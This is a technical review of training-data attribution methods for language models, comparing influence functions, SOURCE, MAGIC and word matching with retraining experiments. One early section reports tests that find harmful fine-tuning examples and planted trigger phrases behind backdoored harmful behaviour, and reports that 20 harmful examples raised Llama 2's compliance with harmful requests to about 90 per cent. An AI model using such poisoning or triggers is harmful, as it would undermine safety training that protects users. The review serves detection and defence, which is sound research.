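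In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples into ordinary instructions and used a harmful response as the query. Another task had several classes of training example, such as five emotions or ten kinds of grammatical change. In the last, they planted phrases that trigger harmful behaviour. The table shows how often, in per cent, the top-ranked example belonged to the expected group. The influence columns give the best of the three gradient methods:

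| Test | Influence, Llama 2 | Representations, Llama 2 | Influence, Mistral | Representations, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Grammatical changes | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 73.0 | 100 | 82.0 | 100 |
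| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

When 8 per cent of the data was harmful, the best gradient method on Llama 2 did about as well as a random choice would have.

Most of these tests do not measure the effect of retraining. An example that resembles the query can still have almost no influence, as with FastIF's nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues, however, fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected from the three class datasets. Representation similarity produced better training sets for emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

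The harmful-data test has a firmer causal basis. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 complied with 0.24 per cent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on benign examples alone raised this to 0.48 per cent, while fine-tuning on the mixed set raised it to 90.48 per cent. The 20 harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the large increase, yet the gradient methods usually ranked a benign example first.

One of three causes that Li and colleagues propose is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, which would explain why LiSSA's results were so close to those of gradient similarity. They argue that this happens when the Hessian has few curved directions, but that is not sufficient, because the training gradients tend to lie in those directions. Damping removes the correction for curvature only if it is large compared with the curvature in those directions. With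 damping of 0.1, for example, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction and about 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10.

They also blame uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

They think the most fundamental cause is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on benign data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but had vastly different effects on safety. This is weak evidence against the formula, because an influence score multiplies the shift in the parameters by the query's gradient, so two shifts of the same length can have very different scores.

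### Was the test or the method at fault?

Other work suggests three explanations for poor agreement between scores and retraining, although none was a direct response to Li and colleagues. The PBRF results suggest that researchers were testing against the wrong target. Removing too few examples may also lower agreement, since Bae, Lin and colleagues found that correlations fell for every method they tested when they removed a single example instead of a larger group. They also average over repeated runs, because a single run can hide a real effect.

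These explanations weaken the evidence from leave-one-out tests on small networks. They explain the harmful-data result much less well, because the group had a very large effect and the expected answer did not depend on small differences between retraining runs. That result could mean that the idea of influence fails on language models, or only that the fast approximations do. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and neither DataInf nor LiSSA follows the training run that produced the model. Methods that do follow it help distinguish the two possibilities.

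### Following the training run with SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation traces the effect of an example through the steps of training. Removing the example from one step displaces the parameters by the step size η times the example's gradient. Each later step multiplies the displacement in a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and ten later steps, a curvature of 1 shrinks the displacement to 35 per cent of its original size, while a curvature of −1 enlarges it to 259 per cent. Schioppa and colleagues point out that TracIn leaves out the factor 1 − ηh.

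A direct implementation needs the parameters from every training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, storing them for 1,000 steps would take 14 terabytes. SOURCE, the method from Bae, Lin and colleagues, instead divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and the curvature as constant within each one. Their experiments used six saved models.

With constant curvature, the effects of all the steps in a segment have a simple sum. For K steps and a gradient of 1, it is

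(1 − (1 − ηh)^K)/h

With h = 0.01, η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the sum is about 63, whereas the ordinary formula gives 1/h = 100. With many more steps, the sum approaches 100. SOURCE therefore gives less weight than the ordinary formula to directions in which training has not had time to converge, and it does not assume that training reached a minimum. It can also treat pre-training and fine-tuning as separate segments.

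SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. Bae, Lin and colleagues report that it predicted the effects of removing groups of training examples better than earlier methods, most clearly for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. SOURCE requires gradients from several saved models instead of one, so scanning the training data takes several times as much computation as with EK-FAC alone.

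### MAGIC and the exact derivative

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative of the query's loss with respect to every training example's weight, through the entire training run. Its algorithm, REPLAY, works backwards from the final model without keeping every step's parameters in memory. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for training a policy by imitation, calls the resulting memory requirements practical.

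Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produces the same model. This removes the variance term from the error. It also changes the question from the usual one, about a typical retraining run, to how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Averaging the predictions over several random starts would answer the usual question.

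MAGIC was tested against existing methods, including EK-FAC and TRAK, by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the training data. On ResNet-9, an image classifier, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC, while existing methods did no better than chance.

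This result supports Li and colleagues' finding that fast scores can fail on language models, but it counts against their most fundamental explanation. A derivative with respect to the weights of training examples can predict a language model's behaviour almost perfectly if it follows the actual training run, so the baselines' failure must come from the formula for a trained minimum or from the approximations to it. However, random removals of 1 per cent are a favourable case for a linear estimate, so the correlations do not show how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing a large, closely related group. Koh and colleagues found large errors for such groups even in logistic regression.

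MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, in which a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth in this sense, but researchers can often modify them to be. A developer must also repeat the training run exactly, which rules out most models downloaded without their data and training records.

The main obstacle is computation. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each query needs its own backward calculation, which takes an amount of computation comparable to training the model. One calculation covers every training example, so it is far faster than leave-one-out retraining, but tracing 100 errors separately would take roughly as much computation as training the model 100 times. A developer could use the average loss on all 100 errors as a single query, but would lose the separate rankings.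 The method may be practical for a short fine-tuning run, but almost no one has the computing resources to use it for pre-training.

### The optimiser, the learning rate and the remaining steps

Scores from a method that follows the training run can still be inaccurate if the method simplifies the training steps. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that assume plain gradient steps, while developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW sets the size of each update using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Removing an example therefore changes the later updates through these averages as well as through the parameters.

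Deng and colleagues derived scores that account for this. They compared both versions with the effect of removing an example from a single training step and repeating the rest of the run. The table gives Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates, which set the overall step size:

| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient steps | AdamW steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
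| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation, whose error grows with step size and accumulates over the rest of training. On the small image classifiers, the AdamW version ordered the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, but much less accurately near the beginning. This fits the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed.

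A ranking of the whole training set can therefore mix reliable scores for examples the model saw late with unreliable ones for examples it saw early. Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. On the same small classifiers, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. They have not tested their analysis on models larger than Llama 3.2-1B or applied it to MAGIC.

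## Are the top-ranked examples relevant to the output?

A ranking helps a developer diagnose an error only if its first few examples are relevant to that error. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations on pre-training data did not verify that highly ranked texts had the property behind the model's output. A text can instead rank highly because it shares some other feature with the query. They trained models on data in which they knew the source of a piece of knowledge, so that they could measure how often the ranking finds the right texts.

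### Removing a pattern and looking for it

The experiment covers four grammatical patterns and a collection of facts, and has four steps:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the pattern or support the facts.
2. Train one model on the whole training set and another, from the same initial parameters, without those sentences.
3. Keep a test question as a query only if the first model gets it right and the second gets it wrong.
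4. Rank the training sentences for the first model and count how many of the top ten contain the pattern or support the fact.

The share in the last step is the precision at ten. The third step makes it plausible that the removed sentences taught the model the answer.

The models follow the design of GPT-2 and have 125 or 356 million parameters. Their training sets range from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, from which Sindlinger and colleagues ranked a sample of 5 million sentences. Each grammar question is a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The main ranking uses a contrast, which measures how much more a training sentence helps the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one.

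The table gives results in per cent for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns are precision at ten.

| Correct / incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
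| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. For sentences with "there", eight or nine of its top ten examples had the pattern, but for reflexives such as "himself" only three did. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest method, though TrackStar did much worse on questions.

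The facts come from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model must pick the right entity from a list of up to 60, and a fact counts as learned only if the model does so for three different wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. Precision was at most 35 per cent for the 5.6-billion-token model and 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

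Even 26 per cent is far above chance. If 1,000 of the 5 million candidate sentences mention both entities, that is about 0.02 per cent, so a random top ten would almost never include one. But a developer who finds two or three sentences that mention the fact in the top ten still has to work out why the other seven or eight ranked so highly.

BM25, the word-matching score, found reflexives perfectly. The two sentences in a pair share every word except the reflexive, so the BM25 contrast is highest for sentences with "himself" and without "herself", and nearly all of those contain the pattern. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The contrast lowers BM25's performance on facts because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as highly as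 one that mentions both France and Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better on facts.

Removing the contrast hardly changed the influence rankings for facts, questions and sentences with "there", but the contrast was necessary for reflexives and words like "anymore". A developer tracing an error can often form a similar contrast from the model's wrong answer and the correct one.

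These percentages also depend on which queries count. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for sentence length, K-FAC's precision rose from 30 to 46 per cent for reflexives and fell from 51 to 28 per cent for "anymore" and similar words. That fall reflects a drop from 33 queries to 8. The order of the methods stayed the same. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

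A more accurate curvature estimate made little difference to how many of the top ten sentences were relevant. In a test with 500,000 sentences, mean precision was 56.1 per cent with EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues and 55.9 per cent without them. Query batching, which compresses the query gradients, changed the order of the relevant sentences considerably. Its rank correlation with the other versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC was only 0.20 to 0.75, but its precision was within 6 percentage points of the best version's. This comparison used only 16 queries per pattern, but it suggests that two approximations can rank individual sentences differently and still find similar numbers of relevant ones.

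### Sentences with half the pattern

Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar contained part of the pattern. For "the boy hurt himself", a partial match would be "the boy hurt his knee", which has a pronoun that refers back to the subject but isn't reflexive. For "anymore", which normally needs a negation, the ranking included sentences that had a negation but no word like "anymore", or such a word but no negation.

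Among the top-ranked sentences with the whole pattern, about 30 per cent of those for "anymore" and similar words used a different word of the same type from the query, such as "ever". For reflexives and questions, fewer than 3 per cent did, so these rankings mostly found sentences that shared the query's words. Precision on these two patterns was also only slightly higher for pairs that the model had learned from the removed sentences than for other pairs. If the ranking finds much the same sentences whether or not they made a difference, it is probably responding in part to shared words.

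Retraining can establish whether a model learned anything from half a pattern, which reading the sentences can't do. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a team at Yale used EK-FAC on five models with 67 million parameters to rank about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for 15 grammatical patterns. Each query was the average loss on several hundred minimal pairs. For each pattern, the team set aside all sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most helpful of the rest, retrained the model from scratch and tested it on new pairs.

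For every pattern and every model, removing the pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The drop was also specific to the pattern whose evidence was removed. Compared with the original models, removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3.

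Shared vocabulary explains little of this. The influential sentences scored only 15 to 33 per cent higher on BM25 than the random group, and removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage. Shared structure seems to matter more. The team's filters break each pattern into several structural conditions. For the 11 patterns that allow a comparison, the influential sentences met these conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. For example, one test pair has a relative clause between the subject and "themselves". One influential sentence for this pair was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

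This is good evidence that texts without a pattern can help models learn it. But the 60,000 sentences were removed together, so the result doesn't show that any one of them had a noticeable effect. The largest falls tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models chose the correct sentence only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The team also did not check the selected sentences by hand, so the filters may have missed some direct examples.

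### Where word search wins on facts

Earlier studies of facts gave influence methods worse results. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise three of them:

- *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) used a model fine-tuned on facts that it had not known before. BM25 found the training examples that stated a fact better than either TracIn or a search by embeddings.
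- Chang and colleagues found that their own method, TrackStar, was worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state or imply a fact.
- *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis and colleagues, 2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

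BM25 does not score highest on DATE-LM, a benchmark for data attribution that Jiao and colleagues introduced in 2025. Kachler and colleagues ran two of its tests on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. In the first, each method searches 5,473 training examples for those that express the fact in each of 66 queries. Recall is the share of these matching examples that appear in the top 50. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first result is correct, ½ if the first correct result comes second, and so on. The second test is the search for toxic examples in which Influcoder came close to LESS, scored on precision and recall as before.

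| Method | Facts: recall in top 50 | Facts: mean reciprocal rank | Toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.349 | 0.583 | 0.292 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.791 | 0.404 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.493 | 0.836 | 0.631 |
| LESS | 0.499 | 0.767 | 0.659 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.765 | 0.152 |

All three gradient methods beat BM25 on facts. This may be because the pool of 5,473 examples contains far fewer misleading texts than a pre-training set.

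The toxicity results also differ from those of Li and colleagues, who found that representation similarity was much better than gradient methods at finding harmful training data. Here, representation similarity is worse than gradient similarity and LESS, and only DataInf does badly. Li and colleagues included DataInf in their tests, so their results may reflect particular methods and datasets more than gradients in general.

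### Can a text cause an answer without stating it?

All of these fact-tracing tests count a text as relevant if it states or supports the fact, whereas an influence score estimates the text's effect on the answer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* points out that relevance and influence can differ. A highly ranked text that doesn't state the fact might be a real cause of the answer or a mistake by the method, and there is no developed theory of how models learn facts to help tell which.

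For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France. Only 19 per cent mentioned both. A few named the relation with a different entity or none, such as a sentence containing "capital of" but neither France nor Paris.

There is good reason to think that such sentences can be real causes of the output. Frequent training on the word "Paris" raises the probability that a model assigns to it as an answer to many questions, including those where it is correct. Christoph and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that models sometimes recall a fact even when its two entities never appeared together in training. They attribute this to the general probability of the answer and to what the model learned from related facts.

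The filtered models show the same thing. The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens had learned roughly 113 of the 601 test facts. The model trained without the supporting sentences got 52 of those wrong, so it still answered more than half of them correctly. It also got about 30 others right that the first model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by interference between answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. If filtering can correct answers in this way, it can probably spoil some too, so a few of the 52 lost facts may not have depended on the sentences that state them.

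The low precision for facts may understate how well influence functions work. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, the filter removed sentences that mention it even without the other entity. But only sentences that mention both entities count as correct results. A highly ranked sentence that mentions only one would therefore count as a miss, even if removing it helped to erase the fact.

None of this proves that the single mentions are the true causes. That would take an experiment like the one on grammar, in which researchers remove highly ranked texts that don't state the fact and compare the effect with that of removing similar random texts.

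The distinction affects how a developer should interpret a ranking. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If a document with the same error ranks highly, the developer can correct or delete it. If the top ten examples are ordinary sentences about Sydney, the model may have made the error because its training data mentions Sydney far more often than Canberra. In that case, no single document caused the error, and deleting the ten sentences would change very little.

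### A second model as the judge

Guo and colleagues tested whether influential examples helped a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's outputs, so they didn't have to judge the examples' content. They trained the simulator on the same inputs as the first model, but with the first model's predictions as labels. For each query, they trained the simulator further on a single influential example and measured its loss on the first model's prediction. If the loss fell, the example carried some information about how the first model behaves.

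Training on a helpful example improved the simulator when the first model's prediction was correct, and training on a harmful one improved it when the prediction was wrong, because the harmful example pushed the simulator towards the same mistake. Influential examples generally had a larger effect than random ones. Drawing the random examples from each of the three labels separately helps to rule out the possibility that any example with the right label would have the same effect.

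The test used only 20 queries, 10 with correct predictions and 10 with wrong ones. For each query and type of example, Guo and colleagues tried 10 different examples at 50 learning rates, but this doesn't make up for the small number of queries. The simulator was also nearly a copy of the first model, so an example that moves one towards an answer should usually move the other in the same direction. The experiment supports the claim that individual highly ranked examples push a model in the predicted direction. It doesn't show that a person who reads these examples would understand the error, since no people took part.

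### Large gradients and short texts

An influence ranking can also contain texts that are irrelevant in every sense, often because their gradients are large. Without the curvature correction, the magnitude of a score is the length of the query's gradient times the length of the training example's gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so only the other two factors affect the ranking. Suppose an unrelated text has a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of 0.02, while a closely related one has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The products are 2 and 0.9, so the unrelated text ranks higher. Its gradient has the same length for every query, so it can rank near the top for many of them.

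Guo and colleagues found a similar lack of specificity when they mapped the influence of training examples on 400 wrong predictions. A quarter of the predictions came from MultiNLI and the rest from HANS, a test set with three groups of sentence pairs that invite misleading shortcuts. When training examples influenced two groups, their average influence on one correlated strongly with their average influence on the other, at about 0.99 between the HANS groups and 0.67 to 0.92 between HANS and MultiNLI. Either large gradients or a shared cause behind the errors could produce this pattern.

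RelatIF, which Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite introduced in 2020, adjusts for gradient size. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, describe how it works. The ordinary formula gives every training example the same small extra weight ε. RelatIF gives each example as much weight as it can have without shifting the parameters by more than a fixed distance δ. Since the shift for an example z has length ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖, the largest allowed weight is δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. Leaving out the constant δ, the score becomes

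I(z, q) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

This measures the effect on the query relative to the effect on the whole model, so a text that changes everything a little loses its advantage over one that mainly changes the answer in question. The Yale team used a variant that divides by √(∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)), the square root of the magnitude of the example's self-influence. If H is the identity matrix, both versions rank examples by the cosine between gradients. Kachler and colleagues use this cosine for the same reason. With it, the unrelated text in the example above scores 0.02 and the related one 0.9.

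Liu and Yang argue that large gradients also make the estimates less accurate. With a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they removed 100 training images one at a time and retrained. The error in the predicted parameters grew in proportion to the size of the removed image's gradient. In their language models, some texts with very large gradients ranked at the top even though removing them had little or no effect on the parameters.

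Normalisation hides influential examples with large gradients, such as the lone 12, and it also favours very short texts. Suppose the tokens in a text contribute gradients of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and only one token matters to the query. The gradient of a text with m tokens is the sum of these gradients, which has length √m. The ordinary score is 1 for a text of any length, but the cosine is 1/√m, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.1 for 100. A short text that only mentions the right word can therefore outrank a long passage that explains the fact.

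Sindlinger and colleagues found that about 22 per cent of the top ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model's rankings had no finite verb, and most of those mentioned a correct entity. One example was "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these results to normalisation, which they apply to all their scores. A developer could exclude very short texts or compare texts only with others of similar length, though a short text may occasionally be the real cause of the output.

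Dividing by the length of the whole gradient can also give a text with a relevant token a low score if an irrelevant token has a much larger gradient. For example, if the relevant token's gradient has length 1 and the irrelevant token's has length 20, the text's cosine with the query is only about 0.05. Liu and Yang's method, HAIF, therefore scales every token's gradient to length 1 before adding them, which raises the cosine to about 0.71. HAIF then also divides by the length of the sum, so it still favours short texts. Liu and Yang also tested a version without this last division, which would give the texts of four and 100 tokens the same score.

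They tested HAIF on invented people, each with a short biography in the training data. The model had to answer a question about a person, and a method succeeded if it ranked that person's biography first. HAIF improved accuracy by between 21 and 74 per cent over the best existing influence methods, depending on the model. In a harder version, the biography names the festival on which the person was born, and the model has to give the date. The answer then shares no text with the biography, and the improvement was between 3 and 46 per cent. The correct result is unusually clear in these tests, because each answer depends on one known text. But that text contains the person's name, so a developer who knows whom the answer concerns could probably find it with an ordinary search.

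## Can influence find faulty training examples, and does deleting them help?

The large gradients that push unrelated texts up a ranking also help find wrong labels. A mislabelled example usually has a different label from the examples it resembles, so the model fits it badly for at least part of training, and its gradient is large. Self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, uses these large gradients to find mislabelled examples without a separate query.

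### How self-influence exposes a wrong label

When a training example is its own query and the curvature is positive in every direction, the influence score is never positive, because giving an example extra weight cannot raise its own loss. High self-influence therefore means a large negative score. In the dataset of ten numbers, the 12 scores −81 and each 2 scores −1.

Sorting by loss would also put the 12 first, with a loss of 40.5 compared with 0.5 for each 2. The two rankings can differ when the curvature varies. Suppose a model predicts the mean of each of two groups, one with eight numbers and one with two, and one number in each group lies 3 above its group's mean:

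| | Number in the group of eight | Number in the group of two |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Self-influence | −11.25 | −45 |
| Loss after refitting without it | 5.9 | 18 |

Both numbers have the same loss, but the one in the small group has pulled the mean halfway towards itself, which hides half of its error. Self-influence accounts for this pull. It is also high for correct examples of a rare kind, so a high score is a reason to check an example, not proof that it is faulty.

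Koh and Liang tested whether influence can find mislabelled examples in a set of 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam. They flipped a random 10 per cent of the labels, fitted a logistic regression and simulated a person who checks the emails in ranked order and corrects any wrong label. Over 40 repetitions, ranking by self-influence took fewer checks to repair the data than ranking by training loss or checking at random.

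In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi and colleagues made the errors more realistic. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, then gave 10 per cent of the images the wrong label that this model scored highest. A network trained on the altered data reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on its training labels, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. Its test accuracy was 87.0 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for a network trained on the original data.

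TracIn, which adds up self-influence over several checkpoints, put more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the first 20 per cent of its ranking. Influence functions and a third attribution method each put fewer than half of them there. Memorisation probably explains much of the gap, because a network that has fitted a wrong label has a small gradient on that example, while at earlier checkpoints its prediction still differs from the label. The checkpoints also picked out different classes, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th.

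Correcting the labels that TracIn found raised test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found. But finding 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels would require checking 10,000 images.

### Is self-influence better than loss?

Zhu and Cangelosi looked for existing errors, rather than planted ones, in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They ranked the original training images by self-influence and inspected the top 20. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including two labelled 3 that looked more like badly formed 8s. This is encouraging, but they made the judgements by eye and did not separate wrong labels from ambiguous digits. A developer would want to correct a wrong label but might prefer to keep an untidy digit that is correctly labelled. They also argue that self-influence is a better guide than loss, but give no figures for the comparison.

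Loss is a poor guide to faulty labels when a model has memorised them, but measuring it on examples outside the training set avoids this problem. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes a simple version, in which a developer fine-tunes a language model on a task and then ranks validation or test examples by their loss. Confident learning extends the idea to the training set by splitting it into parts, predicting the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, and looking for disagreements with the given labels. These methods directly measure what self-influence estimates, as with the losses of 5.9 and 18 in the example with two groups, which were calculated without the number in question.

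*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares several of these approaches on image classifiers. Its own score, which needs only the final model, separated wrong from right labels about as well as TracIn's self-influence. In 10 of 11 settings with noisy labels, deleting the examples the paper's audit flagged and retraining gave better results than deleting the same number of high-loss examples. The audit did no better than confident learning, which required four more training runs. All three kinds of deletion improved on the original model in every setting. This is good evidence that deleting mislabelled examples helps, but not that a developer needs influence functions to find them.

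The choice of influence method often matters little in simple tests. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar accuracy for all the methods it compares on sets of 1,000 images with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. On MNIST with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the method in *f-INE* (2025) found about as many of the errors as TracIn and 3.83 per cent more than influence functions, though it beat TRAK by a wider margin of 13.85 per cent.

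Compressed gradients give similar results on language data. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flips 20 per cent of the labels in five language-understanding datasets. Dropping random entries from the gradients detected the flipped labels about as well as compressing the gradients by random projection, and took less computation.

A developer can also start from a particular mistake instead of ranking by self-influence. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten most harmful training examples for one misclassified MNIST digit all had flipped labels. For one misclassified medical scan, only three of the ten had flipped labels, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

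### Misleading patterns in correct data

Some errors come from training examples that are all correct but share a pattern the model can rely on. TracIn found a small example of this in a model that assigns Wikipedia articles to categories. For an article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, the most harmful training articles were about artists with political connections, such as a pop singer who was also a politician. "Artist" is a fair label for the singer, but it weakens the model's association between politics and the politician category.

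In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov studied a more general pattern. They fine-tuned part of BERT-base on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, with the labels reduced to entailment and non-entailment. A model can often guess entailment from how many words the two sentences share. HANS tests for this shortcut with pairs whose second sentence contains only words from the first.

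The first experiment tested whether the rankings had some causal basis. Removing the 10 per cent of training examples that most supported a prediction and retraining lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by 11.6 per cent on average, compared with a change of 0.1 per cent when a random 10 per cent was removed. Removing the examples that most opposed the prediction raised confidence by only 2 per cent, with a margin of 1.4 per cent over five training runs.

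For one query, the model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pair that most supported this prediction was the sentence "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. Other supporting pairs reordered the same words, and the pairs that most opposed the prediction also shared many words. These pairs have little to do with passive verbs, so the model may have reached the right answer by counting shared words.

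To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues compared each training pair's influence score s with its word overlap, the share of words its two sentences have in common, and fitted a quadratic curve:

overlap ≈ a + bs + cs²

If the pairs with high overlap lie at both ends of the ranking, the curve is U-shaped and c is positive. If overlap is unrelated to influence, c is about zero. The average c was 0.0033 for HANS, whether the model predicted entailment or non-entailment, and 0.00065 for ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The model therefore seemed to rely on overlap much more for HANS than for MultiNLI.

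They then took the HANS pairs with the label entailment and added a negation to the second sentence, which changed the correct label. The table gives the average value of c, multiplied by 1,000:

| HANS pairs | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| With a negation added | 0.53 | 0.27 |

After the change, training pairs with negations became more influential and those with high overlap became less so. The model may be weighing one shortcut against the other, or the ranking may simply favour training pairs that share the query's surface features, since every HANS query has complete overlap. Han and colleagues warn that a pattern among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploits it.

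Deleting those examples would be an odd remedy, because a sentence does entail itself. The data probably need more high-overlap pairs labeled non-entailment.

### Contrastive Error Attribution

Wrong labels are easier to correct than wrong sentences. If a classifier has two labels, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount, but a model that writes text has many alternatives to a wrong sentence. Suppose it summarises an article about the England football team but writes "China" instead of "England". Deleting the training examples that make this sentence more likely could lead the model to write "Scotland", or to say nothing about the result.

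A ranking for the wrong sentence also contains many innocent examples. An ordinary football summary teaches the model how to write "have reached the quarter-finals", which makes both the wrong sentence and the correct one more likely. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, remove this shared part by subtraction. A person edits the model's output as little as possible to make it correct, and the method subtracts the score for the wrong output from the score for the corrected one. The scores in this table are invented for illustration:

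| Training summary | Score for the corrected output | Score for the wrong output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary football report | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Report with "China" in place of "England" | 1 | −4 | 5 |

If the reports are ranked by their influence on the wrong output alone, the ordinary report appears to be the main cause of the error. Ranking them by the difference puts the faulty report first.

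Their second change avoids computing a gradient for every training example. It starts from the trained parameters and makes two copies of the model. One takes a few training steps on the corrected outputs, ending at parameters θ_c, and the other takes the same number on the wrong outputs, ending at θ_w. The score of a training example z is

L(z, θ_c) − L(z, θ_w)

A training example z is probably part of the problem if learning the corrected outputs makes z harder to predict than learning the wrong ones does. For very small steps, the resulting difference in the loss on z is proportional to the contrast computed from gradient products without a curvature correction. For larger steps, measuring the loss directly avoids the linear approximation that gradient products rely on. The scan is also faster because it needs only the loss on each training example, not the gradient.

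The third change deals with noise in individual scores. The top of the ranking was very accurate, but accuracy fell when Ladhak and colleagues tried to find more than about half of the errors. They labelled the top 500 examples faulty and the bottom 500 sound, trained a text classifier to tell them apart, and used it to rescore the training set. The classifier can recognise a kind of error even in an example whose original score is misleading.

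### Planted errors in news summaries

Ladhak and colleagues first tested the method on XSum, a set of about 204,000 news articles with short summaries. They chose four place names and paired each with a wrong one, such as England with China. When the original name appeared in both an article and its summary, they replaced it in the summary with 50% probability. This produced between 722 and 2,383 faulty summaries for each pair. They then trained BART-base, a small language model, on the altered data. For each pair, they used five of the model's errors as queries, along with corrected outputs that restored the original name.

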